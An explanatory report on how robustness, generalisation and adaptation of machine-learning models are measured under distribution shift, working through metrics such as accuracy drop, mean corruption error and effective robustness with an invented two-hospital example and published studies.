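# Measuring robustness, generalisation and adaptability of AI systems when conditions change

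## What do robustness, generalisation and adaptation mean when conditions change?

A machine-learning system finds patterns in training data and applies them to new cases. Before putting it to use, developers normally test it on examples kept out of training and report the share it gets right. These examples usually come from the same source as the training data, but later cases often differ because hospitals buy new scanners, diseases spread and recede, and fraudsters change their methods. Any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use is called distribution shift. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of models that work on networks of linked data, reports this problem in nearly every field of application it covers. For instance, medical models from one hospital perform worse at another, and fraud detectors become less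 accurate as fraud patterns change.

Researchers have proposed many measures of how well a system copes with changing conditions, from the drop in accuracy to composite scores of "adaptability". These measures are hard to compare, partly because people use the words robustness, generalisation and adaptation loosely, and because a system can have one of these properties without another.

### What a held-out test can predict

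Testing on examples kept back from training goes by the name of the holdout method. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out the inference behind it. The test yields an *empirical error*, the average error of a model f over the n examples in the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ a rule that scores each prediction. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂(f) is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that. The developer wants to know the *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average of ℓ over the whole population of cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which R̂(f) is a valid measure of R(f). First, the test data must be independent of the model, so nobody can have trained on them. Second, they must be independent samples from one fixed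 distribution ("i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed). Third, there must be enough of them.

The size of the test set is the easiest condition to check. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, chance alone will cause its measured accuracy on 100 patients to vary between roughly 84% and 96% in 95 tests out of 100. With 10,000 patients, the range shrinks to about 89.4% to 90.6%. But adding patients from one hospital only makes the estimate more precise for that hospital's population, and provides very little information about accuracy on patients at another hospital.

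*Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had blood from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected the healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Holding out a fifth of the samples for testing would not have exposed the problem, since the held-out healthy samples would also have come from students.

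Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the main mathematical theories of how learned models carry over to new data assume i.i.d. data, so no guarantees hold in general when the test data come from a different distribution. Test data from the training distribution are usually called *in-distribution* (ID), and test data from a different one are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The term "OOD" by itself doesn't specify what has changed, as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*.

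### Covariate, label and concept shift

The standard way to describe the change starts from the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of input X and label Y. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, there are two equivalent ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y) describes how often each label occurs. P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a given input, and P(X | Y) gives the probability of each input for a given label. Each of the three standard types of shift is an assumption about which of these distributions changes.

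In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given an input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might then be tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) held fixed. For example, flu causes the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more people have it in January. Suppose 90% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a fever. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu in summer, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If 30% have flu in winter, the chance is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. A classifier that learned from summer patients to label a fever "probably not flu" would be wrong about most feverish patients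 in winter.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the right answer for the same input has changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary by region across the United States. A system that learned in one region to label a fizzy drink "soda" gives the wrong word where people say "pop". Wong's (2022) lecture notes, *Distribution shift*, list soda and pop under covariate shift instead. Both choices are defensible because the type of shift depends on the task as well as on what happened in the world. If the system has to produce the word, the label has changed, but if it has to classify a text containing the word, the input has changed.

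The scheme has other limits. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls covariate and label shift arguably the most popular assumptions, but reports the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common problems of moving a model between domains. He analyses a type of shift that includes both. Concept shift is hard to define when the old and new inputs do not overlap. If no cartoon appeared in the training data, there is no old P(Y | X) for cartoons to compare with the new one, so *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats the usual definitions as ill-defined in that case. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which concerns estimating the share of each class in new data, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone under the paper's assumptions.

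Some assumption about how conditions change is still unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the definitions of "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody who sees only the pictures could detect the change, and no classifier could prepare for it.

Shifts can also be distinguished by where or when they happen. *Domain shift* is distribution shift between identifiable settings, such as two hospitals or two kinds of text. A system is trained in the source domain and tested or used in the target domain. *Temporal shift* is distribution shift that occurs over time. Wong treats change over time as a separate property that can accompany any of the three types, and the same is true of domain shift. For example, concept shift can occur between places, as with names for soft drinks, or over time, as with diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Researchers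 can test for domain shift between two hospitals by collecting data from both, but they can't yet collect data from next year's patients. A test for temporal shift therefore has to imitate the situation, typically by training on older records and testing on newer ones.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

*Robustness* here means keeping performance under a stated change, without further learning. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, require a robustness study to specify what the model is robust against. Wibowo and colleagues ask the same of reinforcement learning studies, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, because a method that works when the visuals change may still fail when the environment starts to respond differently to the system's actions.

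*Generalisation* means performing well on cases not seen in training, whether they come from the same distribution or a different one. (Ilievski and colleagues distinguish this sense from two others: the process of forming a general rule, and the resulting rule.) Robustness, which is easily confused with generalisation, depends on how a system's performance compares with its earlier performance, whereas generalisation depends on how well the system does on the new cases. A classifier that gets 60% of cases right at one hospital and 60% at the next is perfectly robust to the move but generalises poorly to the patients at both.

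*Adaptation* means regaining or improving performance by using experience from the changed conditions, such as newly labelled examples or corrections from users. It takes time and feedback, so a single test on the day of the change cannot detect it.

Official documents do not always distinguish these terms. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now being revised, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "robustness or generalizability" as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. The 60% classifier would meet that definition, at least for a move between its two hospitals. NIST uses a separate term, resilience, for returning to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. This is close to adaptation but does not require learning, since an engineer can restore normal function by restarting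 a crashed server. Wibowo and colleagues make a distinction closer to the one needed here, between "immediate generalization", measured as soon as the change arrives, and the adaptation that follows. Immediate generalization corresponds roughly to robustness as defined above.

The difference is easier to see in a plot of two hypothetical classifiers' accuracy on new patients each week. Both read scans at the same hospital, which replaces its scanner at the start of week 10.

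- The first classifier's curve runs flat at 85%, steps down to 83% in week 10, and stays at 83% for the rest of the year. Its developers froze it before release, so it learns nothing from the new scans.
- The second classifier's curve runs flat at 90% and plunges to 60% in week 10. Radiologists correct its mistakes, the system learns from the corrections, and the curve climbs to 88% by week 20 and levels off.

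Before the scanner changed, both systems generalised to unseen patients, the second somewhat better. The first is robust to the new scanner but does not adapt, while the second adapts well but is not robust. The first would score higher in a test in week 10 and the second in a test in week 20, so neither test alone would show the trade-off between robustness and adaptation.

However, performance can rise without adaptation. Dive into Deep Learning describes a product recommender that works all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. If left unchanged, it would presumably do better again the following December simply because the season had returned. To attribute a recovery to learning, a researcher needs a comparison, such as a frozen copy of the same system running on the same data.

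### Two hospitals

The measures in the rest of this report need a compact notation. Let A(s, t) stand for the accuracy of a system trained on data s and tested on data t. The running example is invented, and has two hospitals and a classifier that decides from a scan whether a patient has a certain disease:

| | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at hospital 1 | A(1,1) = 90% | A(1,2) = 78% |
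| Trained at hospital 2 | not needed here | A(2,2) = 80% |

Each classifier is tested only on patients it was not trained on, even when the training and test patients come from the same hospital, as in A(1,1) and A(2,2). So A(1,1) is an ordinary held-out score, of the kind a developer would publish, and it measures ID generalisation. A(1,2) is the OOD score, which the same classifier gets on patients from hospital 2 without further training. A(2,2) is the score of a different classifier, trained on data from hospital 2. Researchers call such a reference system an *oracle* because it gives an idea of what was achievable in the target domain.

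These figures are not enough to identify the type of shift between the hospitals. Label shift alone could account for the whole fall from 90% to 78%. Suppose the first classifier is right about 98% of healthy patients and 58% of sick ones at both hospitals. If 20% of patients at hospital 1 are sick, its accuracy there is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. If half the patients at hospital 2 are sick, its accuracy there is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%. A different scanner (covariate shift) or a different rule for diagnosing the disease (concept shift) could produce the same two numbers.

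Accuracy, in this example, is a *metric*, a rule that turns a set of predictions and correct labels into a number. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a *benchmark* has four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, uses accuracy as its metric, and the best methods now reach about 99.87%.

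*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. In one experiment, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data designed to differ as much as possible from the image benchmark ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking came out the same. This is reassuring for anyone choosing a design. But because the researchers trained every model on the new data, they were comparing A(2,2) with A(1,1). They did not measure A(1,2), the accuracy of a model trained on the old data and tested on the new, which is what matters to a hospital buying a finished system.

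An *index* is a single score that combines or normalises several measurements. Wibowo and colleagues' shift adaptation score, for example, combines performance before and after a change, performance at the end of the test, recovery time and the amount recovered. A simpler index divides A(1,2) by A(1,1), which for the two hospitals gives 78 / 90, or about 0.87. A classifier that fell from 60% to 52% would also score about 0.87, so anyone who reads only the index cannot tell a fairly good system from one barely better than a coin toss.

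## How much performance is lost in a new domain, and compared with what?

The two-hospital example already contains the two simplest measures of lost performance. The *absolute drop* subtracts the classifier's accuracy at the new hospital from its accuracy at the old one:

A(1,1) − A(1,2) = 90% − 78% = 12 points

The other measure is the *ratio* A(1,2) / A(1,1), which came to about 0.87. Both measures compare a system only with its own earlier performance, so a system that never worked well has little to lose. Two further invented classifiers show the consequences:

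| Classifier | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Drop | Ratio | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 78% | 12 points | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| Weak but steady | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Weak and slipping | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The weak but steady classifier scores better than the original on both the drop and the ratio, even though it gets 40 of every 100 patients wrong at hospital 2 and the original gets 22 wrong. The drop and the ratio can also disagree, as they do for the slipping classifier, which has a smaller drop than the original but a worse ratio. If the ratio is calculated from error rates instead of accuracies, the slipping classifier does better than the original, because its errors grow by a quarter while the original's more than double, from 10% to 22%. Which system is called "more robust" can therefore depend on whether the ratio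 uses accuracies or error rates.

### Worst domains and reference models

Developers often send a system to more than one new place. Suppose the classifier from hospital 1 scores 78%, 85% and 62% at three other hospitals. The average is 75%, which gives no hint of the trouble at the last one. *Worst-domain accuracy* takes the minimum instead:

A_worst(s) = min over d of A(s, d) = 62%

Here d runs over all the target domains in the test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) score models this way on a set of satellite images, so each model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

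The lowest score across domains depends partly on chance. If a classifier is right about 80% of patients at each of ten hospitals, and the tester checks 100 patients at each, the lowest of the ten measured scores will average about 74%. The lowest score also depends on which domains the tester collects, so the same algorithms can look fragile or fairly solid. ColoredMNIST, a variant of the MNIST digits, adds colours that hint at the label. The hint is mostly right in two of its usual domains and mostly wrong in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms score well where the hint is right and badly where it is wrong. Adding another domain with a helpful hint left the worst score far below the median. Adding one with a misleading hint brought the two much closer, presumably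 because the algorithms could then train on one misleading domain before being tested on the other.

Some measures bring in a second model as a yardstick. The best known is the *mean corruption error*, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 for ImageNet classifiers. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test pictures, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities. Some corruptions do much more damage than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. For a model f and corruption c, with E the error rate at severity s:

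CE_c(f) = Σₛ E_{s,c}(f) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, mCE(f), is the average of CE_c(f) over the 15 corruptions. A value below 1 means fewer errors than AlexNet.

An example with two corruptions and invented numbers shows what the division does. The reference model gets 80% of pictures wrong under noise and 40% wrong in fog, while a newer model gets 60% and 36% wrong. The newer model's corruption errors are 60/80 = 0.75 and 36/40 = 0.90, with a mean of about 0.83, so it looks more robust. But it may just be a better classifier overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures. If the clean error is 30% for the reference model and 20% for the newer one, the relative values are (60 − 20)/(80 − 30) = 0.8 and (36 − 20)/(40 − 30) = 1.6, with a mean of 1.2. The newer model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted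 pictures, but by this relative measure its error rises more than the reference model's when pictures are corrupted.

### Combining several shifts in one score

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, returned to the simple ratio and averaged it over N shifted datasets. With p_ID for ID performance and pᵢ for performance on the i-th shifted dataset, their robustness score is

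s_DS = (1/N) Σ pᵢ / p_ID

If a model has 90% in-distribution (ID) accuracy and scores 78%, 81% and 84% under three shifts, the average ratio of its shifted accuracy to its ID accuracy is (0.87 + 0.90 + 0.93)/3 = 0.90. Corso and colleagues evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts. The models had to name animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classify land use in satellite images, and find breast cancer in tissue slides. Each task had two real shifts, such as a move to a new hospital, and one mild synthetic corruption.

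Corso and colleagues tested whether robustness to one shift implies robustness to others by plotting the WILDS models' accuracy under one shift against their accuracy under another. The correlation was weaker than the one between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under a shift, so they averaged over several shifts. Because they compared raw accuracies rather than ratios, even this weak correlation may partly reflect good classifiers' tendency to do well everywhere.

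They then took the plain average of s_DS and four other scores to get a *holistic reliability score*. The other four measure ID accuracy, resistance to adversarial attacks (small input changes chosen to cause mistakes), calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and the ability to flag inputs that do not belong to the task. Most pairs of scores were nearly unrelated, with R² below 0.2, meaning that a linear fit on one score explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. One exception was shift robustness and calibration, which were positively correlated on all three tasks. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the best holistic score by 0.12 on average, and fine-tuning large pre-trained models raised it by about 0.08. Training methods designed for robustness across groups of data did not consistently improve s_DS.

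The average, like the ratio inside it, can give a useless model a high score. On a two-class task with equal numbers of each class, a model that ignores the image and always reports a 50% chance of cancer has an ID accuracy of 0.5. No shift or attack changes its output, so it scores 1 for shift robustness and 1 for adversarial robustness. It also scores 1 for calibration, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and 0.5 for flagging foreign inputs, which it does no better than chance. Its holistic score is therefore (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. Corso and colleagues warn that their score is not comprehensive and that the weights should depend on the application.

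In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) score the two aspects separately for trajectory prediction, in which a system forecasts the paths of road users for a self-driving car. They split about 45,000 driving scenes in three different ways into "seen" scenes, for training and validation, and "unseen" scenes, for testing. Depending on the split, the unseen scenes had many irrelevant road users (who were then removed for the test), unusually high safety relevance, or unusual road layouts. A fourth, random split served as the condition without a shift.

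All the performance measures are errors, so the comparison divides a reference model's error by the predictor's error, and a ratio above 1 means the predictor did better. Each score is the geometric mean of this ratio on the seen and unseen scenes, averaged over five error measures. The reference for *quality* is a naive model that is given only the car's own past path, with no map and no other road users. The reference for *stability* is the same predictor trained and tested on the random split.

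Take the error in the predicted final position of Wayformer, one of four established predictors in the study, on the safety-relevance split. It was 2.11 metres on seen scenes and 2.36 metres on unseen ones, and the naive model's was 10.96 and 11.29 metres. The quality ratios are 5.19 and 4.79, with a geometric mean of 4.99. On the random split Wayformer's errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, so the stability ratios are 1.09 and 0.99, with a geometric mean of 1.04. Averaging the published scores over the three shifted splits gives:

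| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues observe that the models' rankings for quality and stability are nearly opposite. The naive model is worst for quality and best for stability. Its final-position error on the random split is about 10.7 metres, compared with 2.3 for Wayformer. The researchers had expected a similar pattern, because a model that already predicts poorly has little accuracy to lose.

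However, the naive model ranked first because of the split by road layout, where its stability was 1.19. On each of the other two splits it scored 0.95, below MTR. In the road-layout split, its errors were smaller than on the random split even for *seen* scenes, which resistance to a shift cannot explain. Those scenes may have been easier for it, or chance may have played a part, since the study trained each model only once per split. Stability therefore reflects both the effect of the shift and differences in how hard the scenes are.

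The collision figures show why a buyer needs both scores. On the safety-relevance split, AutoBot's rate of predicted collisions rose by 45% from seen to unseen scenes, the largest increase of any model, but at 3.2% it was still the lowest rate. Navarro and colleagues also concede that the choice of reference is hard to justify. A simple rule, such as assuming constant speed, is easy to interpret, but every serious predictor beats it easily. A trained naive model is a more useful reference but is harder to interpret.

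### Effective robustness

Another option is to compare a model with many ordinary models at once. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a pair of classifiers. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second classifier wins on the shifted test by a single point. Since it was 10 points ahead on the standard test, though, its slim lead probably reflects general accuracy rather than any special resistance to the shift. Taori and colleagues would call the classifier with the smaller drop more robust. (Someone who only wants the most correct answers under the shift should still choose the other.)

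To separate robustness from general accuracy, they estimate how well a model *should* do on the shifted data, given its standard accuracy. They test many models that have no special robustness training, plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and fit a line through the points. This gives a baseline β(x), the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. The *effective robustness* of a model f is its distance above or below the baseline:

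ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

In the notation for the two hospitals, acc_ID is A(1,1) and acc_OOD is A(1,2).

Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so the points tend to bend as they near the ceiling. Taori and colleagues straighten them with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The fitted line is then

logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x)

Effective robustness has an obvious loophole. A training method could damage a model's ID accuracy badly and its OOD accuracy slightly less badly, and ρ would go up. So Taori and colleagues pair it with *relative robustness*, which compares a model f′ that received some robustness treatment with the same model f without it:

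τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

A useful treatment should make both ρ and τ positive.

Suppose now that the developers at hospital 1 test dozens of ordinary classifiers and find b = 1 and a = −0.93. With a slope of 1, the odds of a right answer at hospital 2 are a fixed fraction of the odds at hospital 1, here about 0.394. The original classifier has odds of 9 to 1 at hospital 1, so its expected odds at hospital 2 are about 3.55 to 1, or 78%. It lies exactly on the line. The developers then try two treatments:

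| Classifier | ID accuracy | Baseline β | OOD accuracy | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 78.0% | 78% | 0 | – |
| Retrained on blurred scans | 80% | 61.2% | 70% | +8.8 | −8 |
| Retrained on scans from more machines | 91% | 79.9% | 81% | +1.1 | +3 |

Blurring gives an impressive ρ but leaves patients at both hospitals worse off. The only method worth using is the one in the last row, although its ρ is more modest.

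The real experiment had a similar result. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and fitted the baselines to 78 standard models. They separated *synthetic* shifts, which alter existing pictures, from *natural* ones, which use unaltered pictures collected in another way. One natural test used the frame that each model handled worst from a run of nearly identical video frames. On one of the two video datasets, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average ρ of +6.7 points, meaning they did better than expected for models of their accuracy. However, the average τ for treated versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, was −8.5 points, meaning the untreated version classified more of the difficult frames correctly.

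On tests made of newly collected pictures, most robustness treatments had little or no effect beyond what the models' standard accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. The difference gives a ρ of 1.1. Another model trained on the same images had a ρ of −0.23. Training on fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, changed accuracy but not ρ, so the benefit of extra data probably depends on its variety as well as its amount.

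The experiment also shows more directly than Corso and colleagues' plots whether robustness carries over between shifts, because it compares values of ρ. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to artificial corruptions was therefore a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It measures their scores on one ID test and several OOD tests at points during fine-tuning, removes the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts, and correlates the remainders.

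The results for ImageNet classifiers depended on the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, some models trained on more data reached an effective robustness (ρ) of up to 29.1 points, and one adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 and a relative robustness (τ) of 5.7. The finding of "no effective robustness" is therefore specific to particular treatments and test sets, and all of the models date from 2020 or earlier.

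### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

The significance of a model's effective robustness depends on how closely ordinary models follow the baseline trend line. A model 3 points above the line is remarkable if ordinary models lie almost exactly on it, but not if they scatter around it by 20 points.

Theory gives little reason to expect a tight line. The usual guarantees say only that a model's ID and OOD accuracy can differ by at most some distance between the two distributions:

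|acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d(ID, OOD)

For a large shift, this allows almost any arrangement of points. Miller and colleagues examined which arrangement occurs in practice, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they trained a variety of models on one distribution, tested every model on both, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a scale similar to the logit.

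The points fell very close to straight lines, with an R² of 0.995 for 1,060 models of small photographs tested on a re-collected set, 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models of satellite images tested on later years. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its similarity to stored examples, fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. Longer training, different settings and more data of the same kind moved models along a line rather than off it.

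For these shifts, a developer can improve out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy simply by improving in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy can still be large, because the lines ran below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. A model could lose many points and still fall exactly on the line.

Some shifts did not fit the pattern. For the animal photographs, R² was 0.88 for models pre-trained on ImageNet but only 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. Choosing the right line is even harder for models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions gathered from the web. Certain artificial corruptions, notably random noise, also gave irregular results. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the set of tissue slides that Corso and colleagues also used. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital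 ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. This exception matters for the running example because Camelyon17 is the dataset most like it.

The trend can also depart from a straight line because of how the test images were chosen. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight baseline would make older models look fragile and newer ones robust, even though the bend comes from the choice of pictures.

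### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

A line can even slope downwards. Suppose that at hospital 1, X-rays of a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after they have diagnosed it. The tube is a *spurious* feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. A classifier can read the lung, which makes it right 85% of the time at both hospitals. Or it can look for the tube, which makes it right 95% of the time at hospital 1 but only 40% of the time at hospital 2, where most scans precede treatment. If it relies on the tube for a share w of its decisions, then:

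acc_ID = 85% + 10w

acc_OOD = 85% − 45w

With w = 0, the classifier scores 85% at both hospitals. With w = 0.5, it scores 90% at hospital 1 and 62.5% at hospital 2, and with w = 1, it scores 95% and 40%. The score at hospital 2 falls by 4.5 points for each point gained at hospital 1, so a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score at hospital 1 will pick the worst one for hospital 2.

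In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such trade-offs in practice. On Camelyon17, they took ten copies of a network, pre-trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained about 24,000 versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the downward trend obvious. They also showed an upward trend, which suggests that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a peak and then falls.

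They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets using standard training methods. They suggest that earlier studies missed the pattern because they sampled too few kinds of model. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and pooled all ten copies in one plot, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical streak, as in a previous large study. On Camelyon17, however, the trend was faint until they used the diversity method. Their results therefore do not overturn Miller and colleagues' finding that ordinary models often follow a rising line, but they do show that it has exceptions.

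Many benchmarks may show a rising line because spurious features rarely do serious harm in practice, or because the benchmarks are badly suited to revealing that harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Researchers use many of these datasets to test whether a training method stops models from relying on spurious features. This only works if the feature becomes misleading in the test data, as the chest tube does at hospital 2. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and show that under these conditions ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. A strong rising line is therefore a sign that the benchmark is *misspecified*, meaning that it can't test what its users want to test.

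*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the researchers found the rising line in many of the image datasets they checked from WILDS and DomainBed, another popular suite. They recommend favouring datasets without the line and no longer averaging results across datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also suggests looking for new test data where an event such as a pandemic has changed the usual associations.

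The misspecification argument applies only when someone takes a good score on a benchmark like ImageNetV2 as evidence that a model ignores spurious features. ImageNetV2 can still test whether a classifier copes with newly collected photographs, even though accuracy on it has a close linear relationship with accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. The argument also does not establish how common harmful spurious features are outside the benchmarks.

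Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets of OOD data on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Overall results can hide such subsets. Suppose one model scores 85% on ID data and another scores 95%. On half of the OOD pictures they score 80% and 94%, and on the other half they score 70% and 62%. The second model is more accurate overall, by 78% to 75%, but less accurate on half the pictures. The researchers found groups of related examples, sometimes more than half of the standard OOD set, in which higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. Such a search can be expected to find some of these subsets by chance, but the size of the groups and the similarities among their members make chance a less likely explanation.

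All this affects how to read ρ. In the chest-tube example, a straight baseline fitted to the plain accuracies would pass through every classifier, from the one that ignores the tube to the one that depends on it entirely. All of them would have an effective robustness of zero, including the one that loses nothing and the one that loses 55 points. Strictly, ρ measures how far a model departs from the trend among the models used for the fit, and this coincides with robustness only when the trend itself is a sensible expectation. Teney and colleagues distinguish five patterns in plots of OOD against ID accuracy, and ρ means something different in each:

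| Pattern of points | Likely cause, according to Teney and colleagues | What ρ tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | How far a model exceeds ordinary models of equal ID accuracy |
| Vertical streak | Training data leave open which features a model uses | Very little, since ID accuracy barely varies and the slope of the baseline is close to arbitrary |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for anything to carry over | OOD accuracy minus a constant |
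| No clear trend | Training data leave open which features a model uses, and the models also differ widely in ID accuracy | Roughly OOD accuracy minus an average |
| Falling line | Features that help on ID data do harm on OOD data | How far a model escapes the trade-off, but not which end of it the model is at |

ρ works as Taori and colleagues intended only in the rising pattern. With a flat line or no trend, OOD accuracy ranks the models just as well without subtracting the baseline. Relative robustness τ needs no baseline, so it keeps its meaning in all five patterns, but it does need repeated training runs. On Camelyon17, for example, models with the same ID accuracy can score anywhere between 50% and 95% on new data, so the difference between one treated model and one untreated model may be due only to their random seeds.

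## Did the system fail, or did the data become harder?

A classifier can lose accuracy at a new hospital because what it learned does not apply there, or because the patients there are harder for any classifier to diagnose. For example, the new hospital might see the disease at an earlier stage or take blurrier scans. The absolute drop in accuracy includes both effects. Effective robustness does not separate them either, because it compares a model with others trained on the same source data, and they may all fail in the same way.

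An oracle for hospital 2 scores 80%, which makes the original classifier's 78% look much less like a failure.

### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define three measures for models that process language. For the two hospitals they are:

source drop = A(1,1) − A(1,2) = 90% − 78% = 12 points

target drop = A(2,2) − A(1,2) = 80% − 78% = 2 points

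in-domain difference = A(1,1) − A(2,2) = 90% − 80% = 10 points

The source drop is the absolute drop under a new name. It always equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference, because A(2,2) cancels in the sum. So 10 of the 12 lost points reflect the greater difficulty of hospital 2, and only 2 reflect the classifier's failure to carry over. Replacing it with a locally trained classifier would recover just those 2 points. (That does not make 78% good enough. A wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever caused it.)

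The source drop and the target drop can also have opposite signs. Calderon and colleagues name the four possible combinations and illustrate them with invented scores:

| Scenario | Source model on source | Source model on target | Oracle on target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
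| No challenge | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

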